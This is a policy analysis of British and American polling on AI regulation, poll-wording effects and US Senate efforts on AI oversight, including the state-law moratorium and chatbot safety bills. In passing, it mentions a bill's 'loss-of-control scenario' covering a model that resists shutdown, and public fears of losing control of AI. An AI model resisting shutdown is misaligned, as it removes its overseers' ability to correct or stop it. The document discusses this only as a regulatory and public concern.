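Britons distrust their government on AI more than Americans distrust theirs, although the surveys asked different questions. In Stone's survey, 80% of Britons distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all, while 18% had some trust. The most comparable American figure for distrust, from February 2026, was 67%.

In the US, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends heavily on which party holds the presidency, but the available British evidence shows a much smaller party difference. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports an older poll in which only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could regulate AI effectively. The poll covered only two parties' voters at one time, so confidence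 could still change when a new party takes office.

One reason for the distrust is a suspicion that ministers are too close to technology companies. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Just over half did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Distrust of both the government and the companies helps explain why 89% thought it important that AI be regulated independently.

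Trust also differs between ethnic groups. The online edition of Stone's study, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, found that 31% of people from ethnic minorities trusted the government on AI, compared with 16% of White British people. Ethnic minority respondents were also more excited about AI, but 79% of them wanted strong regulation, only seven points fewer than White British respondents.

### What Britons fear

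Britons and Americans have similar worries about AI, and the figures on jobs are nearly identical. In Stone's survey, 74% of Britons expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 10% expected it to create them. In the US, 71% expected fewer jobs (Pew Research Center, 2026). People in both countries also worry less about their own work than about the economy. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 69% of British workers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, but only 38% about their own job. About one person in five expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest.

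Most people also expect the benefits to be unequal. In the King's College London survey, 65% thought the economic gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 38% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025). That 38% is far below the majorities worried about jobs, which suggests that many people who expect job losses are unsure whether the economy overall will suffer.

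YouGov's survey of December 2025 found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned). Quinnipiac's American poll nine months later found almost the same total, 73%, but 38% were very concerned. The higher share of very concerned Americans could reflect the later date as easily as nationality. YouGov polled two online samples of about 1,200 adults each, and 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they approved each action. This is also a worry about loss of control, but over everyday matters such as bank accounts and holiday bookings.

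In Stone's survey, 69% of Britons were concerned about AI's future and 19% were excited, while Pew found that 52% of Americans were concerned. Pew also offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, whereas only 12% of Britons in Stone's survey gave neither answer. If more Americans had been pushed to choose, the two countries might look much the same. The two surveys' questions about the speed of AI development were more alike, and 65% of Britons and 63% of Americans thought it was going too fast.

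Stone found that 51% of Britons were extremely concerned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, and another 26% were very concerned. Respondents considered the loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs both likely and worrying. AI-assisted biological weapons also frightened them but seemed less likely. A government that followed these priorities would probably address privacy and fake content before the dangers that frontier AI bills are meant to prevent.

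British surveys also show unease about the state's use of AI. NatCen reports that concern about AI deciding who is eligible for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. Facial recognition in policing concerned 39% of the public, 52% of Asian people and 57% of Black people. The main American polls on regulation asked little about such uses, so the apparent contrast with the US may reflect what pollsters chose to ask more than a real difference in opinion. Opinion varies greatly by use. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the British government's tracker survey, found that people liked the idea of AI detecting cancer but disliked the idea of it marking homework. In Stone's survey, support for and opposition to sharing National Health Service data with technology companies to improve services were only seven points apart.

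In Britain, as in the US, older people are the most concerned about AI, and young Britons are somewhat more willing to let companies move fast. In the King's College London survey, 57% of people aged 16 to 29 chose close regulation, nine points fewer than the general public. University students were nearly twice as likely as the public to call AI positive for humanity (43% to 24%). But students were also more likely to expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% to 22%).

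### British rules or international ones?

None of these polls asked Britons to choose between national and international rules for AI. *What does the public think about AI*, in which the Oxford research organisation GovAI reviewed many surveys, found general support for international governance, but that does not show whether people would want Britain to wait for other countries before regulating AI.

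The closest available evidence suggests that Britons would not want Britain to relax its rules to compete. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. Fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should prioritise British AI companies even if that meant doing without more powerful foreign products, but this does not prove majority support because some of the others may have had no opinion. Stone found that a clear majority chose the protective side of a question on digital sovereignty (national control over technology and data).

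People can want both national and international rules without contradiction, since a British law has limited reach over foreign developers. A useful poll would ask whether Britain should pass its own law even if other countries had not agreed to do the same.

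## How much do these polls reveal about demand for new laws?

Large majorities in both countries favor regulation when pollsters ask about it. This shows demand for new laws only if people still favor regulation when pollsters reword the question or mention the drawbacks, and if they care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

### One poll and its wording

The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit in Washington, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its best-known result, 68% wanted a formal government review of the most advanced AI models before release. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the question. Voters first read that some officials had warned that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, while others had suggested a review like the one for new drugs. They then chose between two approaches.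 Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies' own tests and "step in mainly after problems occur". Under "safety review", it would create a formal process that models must go through before wide release. Light-touch oversight got 20%, and 12% were not sure.

This question is fairer than many poll questions because voters heard an argument against regulation before they answered. But its wording still favours review. The comparison with drugs makes review sound familiar and proven, while the description of the alternative includes its main weakness, that the government acts only after something has gone wrong. Voters may also have already been thinking about disasters, because the printed questionnaire places four questions about government testing or review before this one, and two of them mention bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

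A USA Today article, reprinted as the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reported that 68% of voters would support a formal review, without mentioning that they had only preferred it to one other option. The difference hardly matters here, because when the institute asked about a formal review alone, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it.

The alternative offered matters much more for stricter measures. When voters chose between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When they chose between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. A campaigner could accurately cite either 63% or 21% as support for a ban.

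Support for milder forms of oversight also varied within the same survey:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed "off switch"? | 86% | 6% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight? | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
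| Government testing for national security risks? | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries? | 55% | 26% |

Support was lowest for international standards, which voters were told could slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions. This objection probably reduced support, but the policy also differed from the others. A better test of the objection's effect would keep the policy the same and mention China to only a random half of the voters. Rivalry with China can also increase support for rules. Limits on sharing AI hardware and software with China, Russia and other adversaries had 64% support, with more Republicans than Democrats in favour (72% to 61%). None of the institute's questions mentioned a personal cost of regulation, such as higher prices or lower pay.

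### Agreement bias, missing options and sampling error

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer gives them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. This bias probably inflated the off-switch result, because voters saw a single statement with no argument against it. Two similar statements got 84% and 82% agreement. One combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with the claim that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A voter who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no suitable answer.

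A week after the AI Policy Institute's survey, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported or opposed each of a list of regulations. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported independent review before companies deploy a model, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The 89% figure is 21 points higher than the AI Policy Institute's 68%.

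Part of that 21-point gap may come from a missing "not sure" option. Verasight's published answers to a similar question, on disclosing test results, add up to 100% with no one unsure. Leaving out the AI Policy Institute's unsure voters raises support for review from 68% to 77% (68 ÷ (68 + 20)), which would explain about nine of the 21 points. The rest may come from the lack of a rival option, or from polling all adults instead of likely voters.

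Leaving out unsure respondents also brings two polls of Republicans into line. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) described a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. In that survey, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing before release, with nobody unsure. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of Republicans favoured required review, or 72% when the unsure are left out.

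Chance explains much less. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With 1,007 people, the margin is at most 3.1 points, when p is 0.5. The AI Policy Institute reported 4.2 points, presumably to allow for weighting. Weighting counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. Squaring the ratio of 4.2 to 3.1 gives about 1.85, so these 1,007 people were about as informative as 540 chosen at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a similar factor, 1.67, for its survey of June and July 2026.

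The 68% therefore represents a range of about 64% to 72%. Among the roughly 339 Republicans, the margin of error is about seven points, so their 64% is still a majority at the low end of the range. But these calculations assume that respondents were chosen at random, and the institute used panels of people who volunteer to take online surveys. In its defence, the institute cites a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. YouGov also polls volunteers, so the test cannot rule out a bias that both panels share.

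### What sponsors want from polls

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it also uses polls to argue for legislation. In *New Polling* (2026), it announced a survey of competitive House districts and said that voters "want lawmakers to act". Later, in June, it published a second survey titled *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

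A sponsor with a cause can influence the impression a poll gives without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and which answers to emphasise. The AI Policy Institute's report on the June survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), called differences between the parties "negligible" and put the widest at 11 points, on export controls. But the institute's own tables show Democrats and Republicans 12 points apart on the question that produced the 68%, and 17 points apart on whether a ban was better than no regulation (73% to 56%). Majorities of both parties still chose the stricter option on both questions, so the report exaggerated how united the parties were but correctly stated which side they took.

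Polls from opposing sponsors can also conflict. Two groups of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in a New York congressional primary. Each group shared a poll of the race suggesting that its own spending was working, and the results were starkly different, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

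Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI are a useful check. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, voters were divided among the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government answers total 61%, almost the same as the 62% who told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Voters seem more certain that a public authority should oversee AI than about which one it should be.

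### Choosing between whole policies

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers show people two proposals with randomly varied features and ask which they prefer, so people can't simply agree with everything. Because the features vary at random, if proposals with a certain feature are chosen more often, that feature must be influencing people's choices.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, including 2,029 Britons and 2,012 Americans. The proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms made the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of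 proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described both benefits and risks.

Across the seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They preferred government rules to rules written by firms by about three points, and international rules to national ones by a similar margin. The preference for safety was 22 points in the UK and 17 in the US.

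These figures understate how often respondents chose safety over innovation, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. Excluding those pairs, respondents chose the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time across all countries, 69% in the UK and 65% in the US. King's College London found that 66% of Britons favoured close regulation, and the AI Policy Institute found that 68% of American voters favoured review. Such similar results from such different methods are good evidence that about two-thirds of people in both countries prefer caution.

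Lundgren and Tallberg also placed people on a left-right scale, using questions about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. They had predicted that people on the left would favour government regulation more, but found only modest differences. Ideology had little effect on the preference for safety or for international rules, and it did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation at all. Perceptions of AI mattered more, with people who considered it risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, choosing safety more often.

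The ideology results combine seven countries and measure economic views instead of party loyalty, so they do not show that Democrats and Republicans agree. Americans with similar economic views can still support different parties. The polls that asked how much to regulate AI found gaps of 13 to 24 points between Democrats and Republicans.

The experiment also asked Britons to choose between national and international rules, which the British polls had not done. International scope made Britons 3.4 points more likely to choose a proposal, while for Americans the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap of about three points between the countries is no larger than its margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The British estimate is also less precise than the American one, because few Britons with little formal education took part and weighting made some of them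 count 16 times as much as the average respondent. The aim of the rules mattered far more to Britons than whether other countries shared them.

Many respondents paid little attention or knew little about AI. As an attention check, respondents had to select only radio and TikTok from a list of news sources, and 38% of Britons and almost 44% of Americans failed. Across all countries, fewer than one in four correctly answered three easy questions, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company in a list that included a shipping company, a mining company and an insurer. People chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. Inattentive or uninformed respondents may make up an opinion on the spot. But preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check, and people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. Careless answers therefore seem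 to have added noise to the results, but they don't seem to explain the support for regulation.

Hypothetical choices leave out much of a real political fight. Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so choosing one did not mean that a respondent wanted a new law. No proposal came with a price, a tax or a loss of jobs. Respondents also saw no elite cues, which are signals from party leaders about what position their voters should take, and no company advertisements against the proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules focused on safety are more likely to prove "politically sustainable". That depends on whether voters would punish a government that chose differently, which the experiment did not measure.

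### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

Support for a policy matters less to politicians if few people base their vote on it. In a January 2026 survey of 8,559 Americans (Blue Rose Research, 2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Few senior congressional staff also expected AI to be a top issue for voters. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. In the spring, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. The share naming AI or data centres was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff. Their judgement matters even if it is wrong, because legislators act on what they believe voters care about.

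AI did no better in September, when it ranked last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI safety laws. The low ranking is more believable because the sponsor had good reason to hope for a higher one. Half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast.

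AI had still not become a leading issue by the midterm elections. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), a Pew Research Center report from early October, found that the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties. At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' most important issues. Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (2026) reported that half of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care. The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

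AI stayed far from the top in these polls, but they used different lists of issues, so they cannot show whether it rose by a few places during the autumn. Rankings may understate AI's influence, since a voter who fears losing a job to AI, or blames data centres for a high electricity bill, might choose "the economy". In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this prediction about politics in general does not show how those people will vote.

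The evidence on salience is weaker for Britain. YouGov, Ipsos and King's College London measured what people think of AI, which does not show whether they would put it ahead of the health service or immigration when they vote. Stone links worry about AI to Labour's lost voters, but that does not settle the question either.

### When majority opinion becomes law

Majorities often fail to get the laws they favour. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups predicted the outcome much better than those of the average citizen.

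Other researchers dispute what this means. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten proposals, and that the rich got their way only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. On AI, the two groups do not seem to be far apart. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than respondents with none of these, but a stronger preference for government authority over company rules. If AI laws fail, opposition from the well-off in general is probably not the main reason.

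Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. It argues that business usually wins when voters pay little attention to an issue, because politicians defer to managers' expertise and lobbyists face little organised opposition. Once voters care about the issue and keep caring, politicians can gain votes by opposing business, and expertise and lobbying count for less.

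American opinion on AI fits the first situation: support for rules is broad, but voters rank the issue low among their priorities. Data centres are an exception in some places. The Star-Telegram article cited a Gallup survey, released in May, which found that 70% of Americans opposed building them in their communities. On 2 June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, believed to be the first that any city had adopted through a ballot measure. Residents could see what was planned near their homes and vote on it directly, which people cannot do with safety tests for frontier models. Even for data centres, statewide bans have proved harder to pass.

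If voters cared more about AI regulation, the companies' advantage would weaken, but AI could also become a more partisan issue. Culpepper expects parties to compete openly over issues that voters care about and legislatures decide. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, an AI bill could lose the support it needs from the other party because of this competition. A British government with a Commons majority doesn't need opposition votes, so public pressure on ministers could produce a law there even if the parties stopped agreeing.

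## How did US senators come to favour AI oversight?

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, senators from both parties were discussing whether AI companies should need a government licence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

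But the witnesses wanted different kinds of oversight. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, which would rule out requiring licences for AI models. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the AI companies, wanted a Cabinet-level body and access for independent scientists to models before release. Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham also discussed a national AI regulator, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023).

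Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. He reminded Altman of an earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Marcus objected that he did not believe jobs were Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about AI that could manipulate voters, or use the personal data that platforms hold to capture people's attention. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, spoke up for songwriters whose work might be used to train AI models without their consent. Catastrophic risk came up in the hearing, but these senators mostly asked about dangers they already knew from other technologies.

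### A framework and a roadmap

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license AI developers and companies would be legally accountable for harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's other main aims as national security, transparency and the protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. No licensing law followed, and the senators' 2025 AI testing bill left licensing for officials to consider later.

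Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, tried to involve the whole Senate. He and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 senators attended at least one. This is good evidence of interest across the parties, but attending did not commit senators to any position.

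The group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most definite proposal was $32 billion in emergency funding for AI. On regulation, it mostly encouraged committees to "consider" legislation (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). To address the risks of advanced systems, it recommended a law to promote research and asked committees to find a better definition of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. The reaction was mostly unfavourable, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024).

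Schumer left the drafting to the committees and hoped for laws by the end of the year. The Rules Committee took up three bipartisan bills on AI in elections that day, but the process produced no general AI law. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Schumer lost control of its agenda.

### The ten-year moratorium

With no federal AI law in place, states wrote their own, and in 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025). Ted Cruz, the new Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. This is consistent with what Altman had said two years earlier,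 since a company can want one federal licence and no state laws.

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Opponents could not filibuster the package because it was a budget reconciliation bill, but the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions in such bills that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that a state would have to pause its AI laws only if it wanted a share of additional federal broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy.

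Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money a state could lose. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) put it at a share of a new $500 million fund. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the whole $42 billion broadband programme was at stake. She feared that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could use his power over states' existing broadband plans to make states accept the new money and its conditions, so that a nominally optional pause would become almost compulsory.

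Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supported the moratorium, as did technology companies and investors. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, children's groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed it. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". In the Senate, the most determined Republican opponents were Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

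Blackburn was willing to compromise on the provision. Axios (2025) reported that in the last week of June she wrote to the majority leader opposing it, while privately offering Cruz a shorter pause that exempted certain state laws. On Sunday 29 June the two agreed to a pause of five years instead of ten. States could keep laws that protected children online or stopped AI from copying a performer's voice and likeness, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

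That phrase caused much of the dispute. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell argued that it would force states and parents to defend child-protection laws in court against technology companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* replied that the moratorium already exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as those on civil rights and deceptive practices, and that the compromise only named more of them. Both readings were possible, and judges would have had to choose between them.

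The agreement lasted about a day. TIME reported that Blackburn also heard from influential figures on the right, including the podcaster Steve Bannon, who said he had called her himself. Late on Monday she called the language "unacceptable" because it did not leave states enough room to protect children, as News From The States reported, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz maintained the compromise would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement".

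The Senate voted before dawn on 1 July, during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., and the amendment had passed 99 to 1 within 20 minutes, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025). Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted against it, and a person with knowledge of the matter told TIME that he may have done so by mistake.

### How to read 99 to 1

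The amendment deleted a passage from a budget bill and placed no duty on any AI company, so the near-unanimous vote for it does not show that senators supported AI regulation. A senator who opposed every federal rule on AI could still have voted for it to protect state laws or broadband grants, or to finish the bill before the 4 July holiday.

The total also exaggerates opposition to preemption, because the moratorium's supporters knew by then that they had lost. Cruz had offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no list of names, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote (Axios, 2025). A better guide is the number of Republicans who were already willing to defeat the moratorium. Democrats lost a party-line vote a few minutes later by 47 to 53, so with every Democrat on their side, the moratorium's opponents needed four Republicans. They had the four named by The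 Texas Tribune, as well as Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment, and Jerry Moran, whom News From The States expected to oppose the moratorium. These six known opponents were enough to win, but far fewer than the 52 Republicans who voted for the amendment.

Even the two main sponsors did not reject preemption in principle. Cantwell said the vote left room to work on a federal framework. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, wrote that states should be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", and gave her own bills on children and performers as examples. Both objected to removing state protections without federal ones to replace them. The vote is therefore strong evidence that senators opposed that kind of preemption, but weak evidence of what they thought a federal law should contain.

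The dispute was likely to return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it with the long argument over data privacy, in which states kept passing laws, Republicans in Congress kept asking for preemption, and disagreement about preemption defeated federal privacy bills.

### A bill to test frontier models

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the clearest sign before 2026 that senators of both parties would sponsor binding rules on frontier AI. The bill would apply to any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released a model without complying would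 be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require companies to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but the department could not block a release even if the model failed every test. The bill would therefore fill two of the gaps that the British MPs found in the UK's framework, the lack of access to models and of an independent check on safety claims, but not the lack of power to stop a release. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

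The drafting has weak points. A developer that trained a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations to the department, and changing the threshold would take another vote of Congress. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it could cover an ordinary software fault as well as a model that resists shutdown.

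The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the White House was warning at the time that regulation could harm innovation and help China. Hawley and Blumenthal were the bill's only sponsors when they introduced it, so it is better evidence of a partnership between two senators than of agreement between their parties.

### Agreement on chatbots and children

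Support was much wider for the GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025. Its other lead sponsors were the Republican Katie Britt and the Democrats Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Warner's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents in the room.

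The bill would ban AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. Minors could still use general chatbots, but providers would have to verify users' ages and tell everyone that the chatbot is not a human or a licensed professional. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation. Duball explains in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that the bill also lets states enforce their own laws if these protect users at least as well. This clause probably helped, because senators who had fought over preemption a year earlier did not have to do so again.

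The vote was unanimous, but some senators had reservations. Cruz voted for the bill and immediately asked for changes. He thought some chatbots were good for children, and cited a Texas school that teaches with AI. The Democrat Alex Padilla worried about the privacy of age checks, according to Medill News Service. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that every user would have to prove their age, often with an identity document or a face scan, and so could no longer ask a chatbot something anonymously. Blumenthal told colleagues to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists".

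The GUARD Act would not change how frontier models are trained or tested, and Hawley himself called it "very modest". The 22 senators who voted for it would therefore not necessarily vote for his testing bill, but their votes show that Republicans, including Cruz, will vote for binding duties on AI companies when the harm is specific and the victims are children.

### The White House and the state laws

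House Republicans tried again in late 2025 to ban state AI rules, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed, according to Semafor. The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis told Semafor that she wanted a national minimum standard, with states free to go further. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order but can use federal money to put pressure on states. Six Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz said the order would withhold funds from states that regulated AI.

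In 2026 the administration followed the order with a National AI Policy Framework, which again asked for preemption. The White House argued that the framework could succeed only if it applied uniformly across the country. Schatz's group replied with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*. All of its sponsors in both chambers were Democrats. The Republicans who had defeated the moratorium did not join them, perhaps because opposing the president's own order is a more direct challenge than deleting a clause from his budget. Republican unease continued in the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, supported a federal standard but said that "silencing states is not the answer", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering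 Safety Concerns*.

By then states had begun to regulate frontier AI itself. Scott Wiener's SB 53 in California and Alex Bores's RAISE Act in New York both date from 2025, and Illinois added Daniel Didech's SB 315 in 2026, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. California's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

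None of the three was yet law when the Senate voted in July 2025, and they differ from the laws Republicans were defending then. Blackburn praised state rules on cloned voices, sexual deepfakes and robots that stalk people. The compromise she briefly accepted would have exempted such laws and asked states to pause most others, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Senators could make a similar deal in future, giving up the frontier laws in exchange for protections for children and musicians.

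Cruz and the White House have a serious argument for a single national rule. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so one large state can in effect set terms for the whole country, including for voters who had no say in its laws. Marcus, a critic of the companies, warned at the 2023 hearing that different rules in Missouri and California could force developers to train expensive models more than once. Start-ups have fewer lawyers than Google and would find it harder to follow many sets of rules. Chinese competitors may also gain if American companies slow down.

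The burden depends on what the states require. An industry group told Semafor that there were about 1,200 state AI proposals and laws, but most were only proposals. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which is sceptical of state regulation, had counted nearly 100 laws in force that summer. A company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without retraining its model, so Marcus's point applies less to the three frontier laws than to rules about what a model may say. The moratorium's biggest weakness was that it removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

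### What senators want from oversight

The senators who favour oversight give at least six different reasons for it.

| Reason | Senators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn, Britt, Warner, Murphy | Sponsoring the GUARD Act, or, for Blackburn, leaving the deal with Cruz |
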